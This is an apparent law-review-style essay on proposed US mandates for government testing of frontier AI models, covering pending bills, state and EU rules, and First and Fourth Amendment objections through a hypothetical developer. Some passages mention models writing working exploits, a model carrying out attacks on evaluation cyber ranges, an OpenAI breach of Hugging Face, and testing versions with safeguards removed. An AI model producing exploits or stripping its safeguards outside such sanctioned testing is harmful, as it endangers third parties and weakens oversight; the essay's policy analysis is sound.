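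Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it, except on a claim that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority under the Act was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a developer might lose 45 days without any court reviewing whether the facts supported the order.

Still, a developer may launch unless the government finds a specific danger and acts on it, whereas under Gottheimer's American AI Security Act it would have to wait until the review ends or the deadline passes.

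The emergency section would also be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if they tried to do so any other way. Officials therefore apparently couldn't use export controls to restrict a model if they cited that risk or a court found that it was a substantial reason for the restriction.

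The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, but it would not require testing before release. The bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, so it might not have covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

### The Senate draft

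Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill in September that would go further than the FRONTIER Act. It would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.

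Four days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) described a version that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear what "reasonable" meant. These reports rely on unnamed aides and lobbyists, and the senators were still arguing over how much power the government should have. They had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). Cruz had also canceled a committee session on AI legislation that was due to take place before the August recess.

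The table compares what each measure would compel.

| Measure | Access | Reporting | Waiting | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | None | Training plans, security and test results, to Commerce | None | None |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Training, safety tests and deployment plans, to the NSA | 30 days, or 60 if extended | Release generally depends on carrying out NSA recommendations |
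| Warner's bill | NSA, including weights | Public registry | 21 days | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, including weights on request | Code, data and training details on request | No fixed period | None if the developer takes part |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors, for the largest developers | Published plans and test results, confidential incident reports | None | Emergency order on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
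| Senate draft | Government auditors | Proof of reasonable precautions on request | Unsettled | Yes, with a challenge in federal court |

### Prospects after the November elections

None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

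That is enough to move a bill through the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump is the larger obstacle. He said in September that existing law gives the government adequate tools, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he signed an accord with the heads of the leading AI companies that same month, which relied mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

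The American AI Security Act went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees in November. Gottheimer has named national security and critical infrastructure as matters the next Congress could take up early. Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and would then be better placed to promote NSA testing. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

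The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote it, may disagree over how far it should override state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, also opposes a federal limit on how strict state rules can be and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

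In the Senate, Thune will lose control of the agenda. Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, may take it over. She was not part of the negotiations. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her October proposal for "continuous" testing by government and outside groups, under standards that NIST would write. She has not yet turned the proposal into a bill, and her staff left the penalties for later discussion. Still, a committee chair who wants government testing would improve the odds of a mandate more than any of the existing texts has.

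### State laws and the European power to evaluate models

States have passed laws on frontier models that require developers to publish safety plans, but the laws don't require them to let the government test their models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require developers to publish safety plans.

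In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, whose rules on published safety plans closely track the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* warned that the draft could override the three state laws it borrowed from. Much of the current dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about such an override. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing a testing mandate, the country could have national disclosure rules but still no compulsory government testing.

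Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, either when a provider's documents don't settle whether it is complying or when the Commission is investigating a serious risk. The Commission can demand access to a model through an API or to its source code, appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Providers don't need the Commission's approval before each release, but an American developer that sells in Europe may now have to give the Commission access that CAISI can only request.

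## Whether models and their outputs are protected speech

A law that made Tamarack wait 60 days to launch its model would cost the company money, but it would raise a First Amendment problem only if it also held back someone's speech. Tamarack could argue that three things are speech: the human-readable source code its engineers write to train and run the model, the weights that training produces, and the outputs the model generates. Judges have ruled on source code several times but have said much less about outputs. The debate over weights has mostly been among lawyers and law professors.

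Suppose one customer asks Tamarack's model for an essay on why the governor should resign, and another asks for an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into the computer running it. The model writes the essay and an exploit that works. Both answers are text produced by the same weights, but most people would want the law to treat them differently, so a theory of AI speech ought to explain why.

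### Source code as expression and as machinery

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it. Export rules required the State Department's permission, which the department refused for both the program and the paper explaining it. Bernstein sued. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the trial court ruled for Bernstein and compared source code to mathematical and musical notation. The court also treated object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, as a protected language.

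In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for Bernstein, but it limited its ruling to source code. The judges reasoned that cryptographers write source code for computers but also for one another, much as economists draw graphs. The government argued that it was regulating only Snuffle's function, encrypting messages. The panel answered that code can do something useful and still express an idea.

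The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and the government settled before that group could rule. The most famous opinion in this field therefore has no legal force, although other courts still cite it. On Rozenshtein's reading, the panel held only that something can be code and still be speech. Programmers often overstate the opinion as "code is speech."

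The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another challenge to the encryption export rules. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit considered a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The judges agreed that the First Amendment covered the program's source code but upheld an order against distributing it. Although programmers could learn from the code, anyone could use it to unlock a film without reading it. The court treated the order as a content-neutral rule about what the program did, with only an incidental effect on what programmers could learn from it.

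The law professor Orin Kerr argued that the reasoning in *Junger* would extend the First Amendment to almost everything, because almost any object or act conveys information about itself. For example, the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to someone, and the most instructive way to teach bank robbery is to rob a bank. Rozenshtein, who quotes Kerr, would protect code only where its expressive use outweighs its functional use.

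*Corley* explains the difference between the essay and the exploit fairly well, without any special theory of AI. The essay has an effect only when somebody reads it. A security researcher can also learn from the exploit by reading it, but a thief only needs to run it. The government can therefore regulate what the exploit does, even if the researcher loses something as a result.

The code cases help Tamarack itself less, because they concerned people who wanted to publish human-written code. Tamarack's engineers write code too, but the company would keep it secret even at launch, so delaying the launch doesn't stop any programmer from reading it.

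### Weights that nobody writes or reads

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not protected speech. Courts protected source code because programmers read it, but nobody reads weights. Even a skilled engineer can't tell what the numbers in a small model mean by looking at them, and has to run the model or analyze it with other software. In that respect, weights resemble object code, which later courts have mostly declined to treat as speech. People use weights to make a machine produce an output from an input.

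Raw seismograph readings are as hard to interpret as model weights, yet the First Amendment may protect such scientific data. Rozenshtein responds that people value the readings as a description of the world but mainly use weights to run a model.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no human writes the weights, because an automated training process sets them. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as expressive when someone means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. A list of several hundred billion numbers seems to meet neither condition. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify sharing weights as conduct, and cite security research that treats weights as valuable assets that someone might steal.

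The lawyer Michel Paradis makes the opposing case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that a language model's algorithms are instructions, which the government can regulate fairly freely, but its weights are data that encode an enormous body of human speech. He therefore calls such models "pure speech" and would apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at their size, development or distribution. In his view, a model that predicts how proteins fold would get only the protection that scientific data gets.

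Paradis also disputes the claim that nobody expresses anything through a model. Developers choose the training data, and those choices affect the model's answers. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. Courts already protect people who compile other people's speech, such as the editor of an anthology. Paradis adds that a model can be protected even if people can't read it, because the First Amendment protects CDs, whose etched surfaces nobody can read, and instrumental music, which has no literal meaning.

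The CD example shows that unreadable numbers can carry protected speech. But playing a CD reproduces a song that somebody recorded, while running a model usually produces text that nobody wrote beforehand. Paradis concedes that models transform their source material far more than a CD does, but replies that no rule in existing doctrine makes this matter. That may be right, but courts developed that doctrine without considering anything quite like a language model, and a court could easily decide that the difference does matter.

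The argument from choice of training data is stronger for some models than for others. Someone who trains a model on one network's transcripts is plainly expressing a view. Tamarack wants its model to be able to discuss almost anything, so its choice of data is weaker evidence of the company's views.

The same weights can produce both an essay and an exploit, so a court that looks only at the weights can't treat the two differently. If weights are pure speech, a rule against releasing a model that writes exploits faces strict scrutiny, even though the government cares only about the exploits. If weights are machinery, they give the essay no protection, and the customer who wanted it must rely on some other right. Rozenshtein accepts that such a right may exist, noting that the government couldn't ban a video game merely by banning its object code, because players have rights too.

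The speech claim also depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. A company that publishes its weights can argue that a delay stops it from distributing them, so it gains a great deal if Paradis is right. Tamarack can't make that argument because it plans only to sell access, not to publish its weights. It would do better to argue that the model's outputs are protected.

### Salib's case that nobody is speaking

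Salib takes up outputs in the *Washington University Law Review*. He asks whose speech an output could be and rejects each candidate in turn.

Salib argues that a general-purpose model's outputs are not its developer's speech. A video game designer builds a game to convey a message, as in Salib's example of *Papers, Please*, where the player works as a border guard for a totalitarian state. The makers of a general-purpose model want it to be able to produce nearly any statement, including ones they have never thought about or would reject. A chatbot can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, though presumably nobody at the company had a message to convey about rootworms. Developers do train models to be polite or to refuse dangerous requests, but Salib compares that to raising a child. A mother who teaches her son to be kind doesn't become the speaker when he says that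 he loves his aunt.

The user has a better claim in some cases to the output as her own speech, but she usually asks for something she hasn't thought of herself. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine, Betty is the author. Amber can make the poem her own speech by reciting it in the street, and a user can likewise adopt an output by posting it. Salib argues that a limit on what the model produces applies before the user adopts the output.

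The model can't claim the speech because only people have First Amendment rights, and not all people do. The Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad don't have them, and a federal appeals court once said that a talking cat doesn't either. The company that owns the model can't claim the speech either. A corporation's speech rights come from the people who make it up, so on this view it has no right to assert when none of them is speaking.

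This leaves the people who want to read or use the output, and Salib thinks the law protects them only weakly. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Belgian had no rights under the Constitution, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason for it. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court let California prisons refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular inmates. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, thinks *Kleindienst* is really about immigration, but Salib replies that *Pell* has nothing to do with immigration.

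Alternatively, a model might be a tool for making speech, like a loudspeaker or a word processor, in which case courts would apply intermediate scrutiny. Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on where adult cinemas could open. The city had to consider what the cinemas showed, but it was trying to prevent crime nearby rather than suppress the films. Officials would also have to read an output to know that it was an attack on a power plant, but they would be trying to prevent the attack.

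The exploit is an easy case under either version of this theory. Preventing break-ins is a legitimate and important government interest, and acting on it wouldn't mean taking sides in any debate. Salib worries that if courts treated exploits as fully protected speech, they might apply the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. Under that test, the government can punish dangerous advocacy only if the speaker was trying to cause imminent lawbreaking and was likely to succeed. A danger that officials found in testing weeks before launch would seldom be imminent. This worry may be too pessimistic, since an exploit doesn't advocate anything. Paradis, who wants strong protection for models, points out that courts have given the government considerable leeway to punish instructions for making drugs or evading taxes.

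AI-written political essays are a harder case for Salib. He and his co-authors agree in Lawfare that a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government would be unconstitutional, and they are surely right. Yet the statute in *Kleindienst* survived even though it excluded people for advocating communism. If readers of AI essays have no more protection than the professors in that case had, it isn't obvious why a ban on AI essays criticizing the governor would fail. Treating the model as a tool explains this better, because intermediate scrutiny requires a government interest unrelated to suppressing speech.

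### Readers, developers and users as rights holders

The Supreme Court has often held that Americans may receive information and judge it for themselves. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* (2026) that this right shouldn't depend on whether a person or a machine produced the information. His best precedent is probably *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The Post Office was withholding foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it, and the Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the addressee's rights.

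*Lamont* is a problem for Salib's argument. The publication at issue came from China, and its publishers presumably had no more First Amendment rights than the Belgian speaker in *Kleindienst* did. The government still lost, even though the only burden on readers was having to return a postcard. Barthold calls *Kleindienst* "a wash," which seems fair, because the Court accepted that the professors had a right to hear the speaker but not that he had a right to enter the country. These cases make it hard to argue that a reader's right is always weak when the speaker has none, though they don't show that readers of AI output will win.

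Barthold also argues that developers act as editors. A developer selects the training data, decides what the model should aim for and limits what it will produce, much as a newspaper editor chooses articles. When Google's Gemini drew Asian Vikings and Black Nazis in 2024, the public blamed Google, evidently thinking it had some responsibility for what the images expressed, and Google changed the product. Editing can be protected even if a human doesn't choose each item. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the right of a Boston parade's organizers to exclude a group, even though they had admitted almost everyone else.

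Salib's comparison with raising a child fits the rootworm answer better than it fits a refusal. If Tamarack trains its model never to write exploits, that refusal is fairly directly the company's decision, and a law that dictated refusals would override it. The company has a much weaker claim to the details of an answer it never considered. Tamarack probably has no opinion about the governor, and it would be strange for the company to call the exploit its message after trying to stop the model from writing one.

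The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, counts users as speakers too. Its *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* argues that the people who build a model and those who prompt it are practicing a craft, as writers and directors do. The digital rights group EFF (2025) made a similar argument to a court and added that users have a right to receive what a chatbot produces. How far a user is speaking must depend on the prompt. Someone who supplies the arguments for an essay against a governor and works through ten drafts is surely writing that essay. A user who types six words and copies the result mainly becomes a speaker by publishing it.

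FIRE cites Missouri's attorney general, who threatened in July 2025 to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE warns that if outputs had no protection at all, officials could order a different ranking.

These theories explain the essay much better than they explain the exploit. Barthold emphasizes what a text does to its reader, but an exploit can do all its damage without a reader. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* uses as its main example an encyclopedia of mushrooms that wrongly described a deadly species as safe. Two readers ate the mushrooms and needed liver transplants, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's ideas as a defective product. Those readers acted on what they had read, whereas a computer runs an exploit without being persuaded or misinformed by it.

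FIRE accepts that an AI agent acting in the world may not raise the same First Amendment issues as a chatbot supplying information. On the British institute's cyber ranges, Claude Mythos Preview carried out the attacks itself. A person who did that to a real company would be committing a crime, even if he did it entirely by typing commands.

The hardest case is probably a page of plain English that explains how a flaw works, without runnable code. Defenders and attackers would both have to read the page before using it to repair the software or write an exploit. Salib's theory would let the government restrict the page for a good reason, while Barthold's would require strict scrutiny. *Corley* supports the government's position less strongly here because the page does nothing on a computer.

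### What judges have said so far

The Supreme Court has come closest to this question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. A majority of the justices explained that a company engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed, even if it uses algorithms to carry out its rules. But the Court didn't finally decide whether the laws were valid. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws applied to, so the majority's explanation is only guidance to those courts, though strong.

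In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a company that lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful and asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice?" She didn't answer, but Barthold complains that some judges have since treated her question as a holding. Her question also concerned a company using a model to sort other people's posts. A developer that has spent months training a model to refuse certain requests seems more closely connected to the resulting choices than a company that relies on somebody else's model.

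In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway relied on Barrett's question. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that she held the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, and she let the claims about a defective product go forward.

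The judge did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company might have persuaded her later with more evidence about how people build and use the model. But the parties settled and she dismissed the case in January 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning. *The Listener's First Amendment* contrasts it with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which the court applied ordinary defamation rules as though ChatGPT's output were a publisher's speech.

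Courts ruled on several AI cases in 2026 but mostly avoided the question Conway left open. The most senior court to rule was the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Anderegg*. Prosecutors had charged a man with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of children. On August 25 the court affirmed the dismissal of the possession charge because earlier Supreme Court decisions protect possessing such material at home when no real child was involved, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The ruling didn't extend to the other charges. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge thought the precedents required the result but that technology had changed enough for the Supreme Court to give further guidance.

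*Anderegg* gives Barthold some support, since a person had a constitutional right to keep a machine's output even though the output was obscene and therefore unprotected. But that right rests largely on the privacy of the home, so it doesn't necessarily include a right to a service that will produce the output.

A Montana case involved something much closer to the political essay. Montana restricts AI-made fakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election, and a former state lawmaker and his political committee had sent voters mailers that depicted candidates holding pride flags. In September, Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against them because it probably violated their First Amendment rights, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). Salib could agree with that result, because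 the senders made the images their own speech by choosing and mailing them. The judge didn't need to decide whose speech the images were before that.

A Minnesota law comes closer to limiting the model itself. It bans apps and websites that make fake nude images of real people, and xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused on September 4 to block the law, but he didn't reach the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He found that xAI hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm and that its delay in suing counted against it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court later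 paused the law, but the pause is temporary and doesn't settle whether the images are speech.

A pending Florida case may produce a more useful ruling on whether the First Amendment protects AI output that helps someone cause harm. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Capriel (2026) reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* that OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense, and that in October the widow was urging the court to reject it.

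Judges may also avoid the speech question by treating harm as a matter of product design. In June a California state judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube over harm to a young user. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes her conclusion that *Moody* didn't address harm from "the design features of the platform themselves." The government could try a similar argument about a model's ability to write exploits. But a chatbot's main design feature is that it produces text, so a court that took the argument very far would leave even an essay written by a chatbot with little protection.

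### Which demands would still raise a speech question

If courts eventually protect outputs but not weights, a duty to give the NSA access to Tamarack's model would raise hardly any speech question on its own. Officials who run the model in a secure room don't keep a customer from getting an essay, as long as the launch goes ahead on time. Handing over the weights wouldn't count as speaking either, so only the search and property objections would remain. But if Paradis is right about weights, the demand might look like an order to an author to surrender an unpublished manuscript.

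Requiring developers to delay a model's release would raise a serious free speech question. Even if officials were worried only about exploits, a 60-day delay would hold back everything the model can write, including essays on the governor. Courts would have to consider whether the requirement amounts to a licensing system for speech and what limits must apply to it.

An order to retrain the model would interfere with outputs even more directly. If the NSA told Tamarack to make the model refuse requests for working exploits, the government could cite *Corley* and argue that it was regulating what the programs do. An order to block plain-English explanations of software flaws would be harder to defend. Salib and his co-authors describe a test in which experts try to get a model to design a biological weapon. If the model failed, they think, the state could make its developer keep it off the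 market until the developer found adequate controls. Barthold would presumably want to know how much harmless information those controls would block.

Requiring developers to report, or to post the government's verdict, compels speech whether or not courts decide that models are protected speech. Whether outputs are protected would matter here only if a reporting duty were a disguised way of controlling them. xAI argued that California's training-data law was such a disguise, but Judge Bernal found nothing in the statute's text to support that argument, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

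If courts protected neither weights nor outputs, the objections to reporting and posting would remain, while those to waiting and retraining would become much weaker, though they might not disappear. On Salib's theory, Tamarack's customers would still have an interest in reading outputs and using them as tools, so the government would need at least a legitimate reason for the delay, and the law might have to meet intermediate scrutiny.

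Even then, officials couldn't use a test to punish a point of view. The Supreme Court has held that a government may ban "fighting words" in general but may not single out racist ones for punishment. A mandate that scored Tamarack's model on whether it could write a working exploit would be unlikely to violate that rule, but a mandate that scored its essays about the governor would probably be unconstitutional.

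## Being made to hand over a model for testing

Suppose Congress passes a law that requires only access. Tamarack must let government testers use its new model for three weeks before March 1, but it doesn't have to write a report, and it can launch on schedule whatever the testers find. Tamarack could object that the law compels it to speak, that the testing is an unreasonable search, or that the government is taking its trade secrets without paying. The free speech objection is probably the weakest, unless officials ask for a version of the model that Tamarack has never built.

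### Recruiters and parades

The leading case on compelled access is *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), usually called *FAIR*. Many law schools restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. The Solomon Amendment, a federal law, denied federal money to a university if its law school gave military recruiters worse access than other employers got. A group of law schools sued, arguing that the law made them help spread a message they rejected.

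The Supreme Court ruled for the government. It treated the duty to admit recruiters as a rule about the schools' conduct, which left them free to say what they liked about the military. The schools also had to send emails and post notices telling students where to find the recruiter. The Court accepted that these were speech but considered them incidental to the duty to give access. It also held that Congress could have imposed the duty directly instead of attaching it to funding, which makes the case useful to anyone defending a testing mandate.

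A duty to carry someone else's message is different, because that message can interfere with the speaker's own. Massachusetts courts ruled that state discrimination law required the organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade to admit a group of gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish Americans. The Supreme Court reversed in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), because a parade is a form of expression and each group that marches in it changes what the whole parade expresses. In *FAIR*, the Court compared *Hurley* with two older cases, in which a state could not make a newspaper print a reply from someone it had criticized or make a utility mail another group's newsletter with its bills. The outsider's message interfered with the speaker's own in all three cases, but a job interview at a law school doesn't interfere with anything the school is trying to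 say.

An official typing prompts into a private copy of Tamarack's model is much more like the recruiter than the marchers in *Hurley*. The prompts are the official's own words, and no customer sees the answers. The service that launches on March 1 is the one Tamarack planned, and the company can tell reporters that the tests are a waste of time. *Hurley* would be a good precedent against a law that made Tamarack's chatbot begin every conversation with a message from the NSA.

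Tamarack built the model to answer strangers' questions, and the law doesn't dictate the answers, so letting an official question it in private hardly changes the company's message, if it has one. This weakens the argument Tamarack might make that the model's answers are its own speech and that every test therefore forces it to speak to an official.

Tamarack's lawyers would point out two differences between *FAIR* and a testing mandate. The law schools only had to treat the military as well as they treated other employers, whereas Tamarack would have to give officials something that no customer has yet. The Court also deferred to Congress's power to raise armies, and a law about cyberattacks might get less deference. These differences could sway a judge who already had doubts about the mandate, but they don't affect the Court's main reason, that giving someone access is conduct.

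### When testers want the safeguards off

CAISI often tests versions of models with reduced safeguards, which developers supply by agreement. A mandate to supply such a version might not require Tamarack to create anything. Developers usually train a model's general abilities before they train it to refuse dangerous requests, so Tamarack may still have an earlier copy that refuses very little. Some safeguards are separate filters that the company can switch off. Officials who had the weights, as they would under Senator Warner's bill, could also retrain the model themselves.

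If none of that worked, the law would have to make Tamarack's engineers build a new version. The closest comparison is a 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. The FBI had a warrant to search the work iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. His employer, the county, owned the phone and consented to the search, but the phone was locked and could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get around these protections, which meant writing a new version of the phone's operating system.

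Apple (2016) argued in its reply brief that the order compelled speech, because there are many ways to write a program that does a particular job, and programmers choose among them much as authors choose how to write prose. Apple also said that it had taken a public position on privacy when it designed the phone's security, and that the government wanted it to write code expressing the opposite view. It would then have to sign the code electronically, which it considered an endorsement of something dangerous. If the government could order this, Apple argued, it could order an artist to paint a poster for a good cause.

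The government, relying on *FAIR*, replied that it was compelling conduct: the removal of barriers from one phone. It argued that Apple could express whatever it liked in the code as long as the software worked, and that the code would have no audience anyway. Apple answered that hosting a recruiter is nothing like writing unwanted software, and that the First Amendment protects speech even when it has no audience.

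Apple's brief made a serious argument, but no court decided whether it was right. On March 28, 2016, the government told the court that it had got into the phone without Apple's help, and the judge withdrew the order the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. A magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request, but the reason was that Congress had not given courts the authority to grant it.

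Ten years later, in February 2026, the Pentagon made a demand closer to Tamarack's situation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between supplying the existing model on new contract terms and retraining it to remove its safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, which the Act may not let the government demand. Rozenshtein considers the First Amendment question unsettled.

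The best argument for Tamarack may come from *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026). Özden, then a law student, relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for gay couples. Anthropic writes a long document setting out the values it wants Claude to have, and its researchers make many judgments when they train the model on it. On this view, forcing the company to rewrite the document and train a new model is compelled expression, regardless of who owns the words the model later produces.

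FIRE (2026), in a brief with EFF, the Cato Institute and others, defended Claude's safeguards as protected choices about its output. But Özden points out that if only the outputs count as the developer's speech, the government could arguably make the company retrain the model and hand over the weights. Officials would then be running the model, so its answers would no longer be the company's speech. That would fairly closely describe a government laboratory testing a stripped-down copy of Tamarack's model.

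Still, the comparison with Apple and the web designer seems weaker for a test than for a model that the Pentagon means to use. The designer would have had to celebrate a wedding and Apple to vouch for its code, but a company that hands over a test copy does neither. Tamarack's own safety staff probably need something similar anyway. Özden expects only intermediate scrutiny for a neutral rule that a company could satisfy only by retraining its model. The government could probably meet that standard if it accepted an existing version wherever there was one. A company that had never built an unguarded model, and refused on principle to build one, would have a better claim.

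The Pentagon dispute hasn't settled the point either. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and stopped buying from it, but didn't order the company to retrain Claude. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision and rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim, because the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its advocacy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A buyer refusing a product because of its safeguards is also different from a regulator ordering the maker to remove them.

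### Business inspections and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. After the March 1 launch, the amendment would rarely stop officials from testing Tamarack's public service, because they could buy a subscription. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that a detective who bought magazines in a shop open to the public had not searched the shop. Before the launch, though, the model is private, and the version without safeguards stays private afterward.

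An inspector usually needs the owner's consent or a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho refused to let a federal safety inspector into its working areas, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But the Court added that the inspector could get a warrant without suspecting the business of a violation, as long as he was following a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect. A testing agency could probably meet that standard easily. If a statute covered every model trained with more than a set amount of computing, the agency would only have to show a judge that Tamarack's model exceeded that amount.

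The warrant requirement has an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners can't expect much privacy from inspectors. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard, where officers had found stolen vehicles and parts. Under *Burger*, the government needs a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspections without warrants must be necessary to make the regulation work. The statute must also give owners notice of what inspectors may look at and limit the inspectors' discretion, as a warrant would. New York's law let officers inspect only during business hours, and only the yard's records, vehicles and parts.

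AI developers probably don't count as a closely regulated industry today. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though cities had regulated them for centuries, partly because it saw nothing inherently dangerous about running one. That reason helps the government here, since developing a model that can break into a power company is easier to compare to selling guns. Congress might strengthen the comparison by regulating frontier models in detail, but a court would probably want evidence of close regulation beyond the inspection law itself.

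Secrecy would cause another problem under *Burger*. Executive Order 14409 has the NSA decide which models are covered, using a classified threshold. If Congress based compulsory inspections on that threshold, developers could not tell from the law when they had to submit to inspection, and few public rules would limit the agency's discretion.

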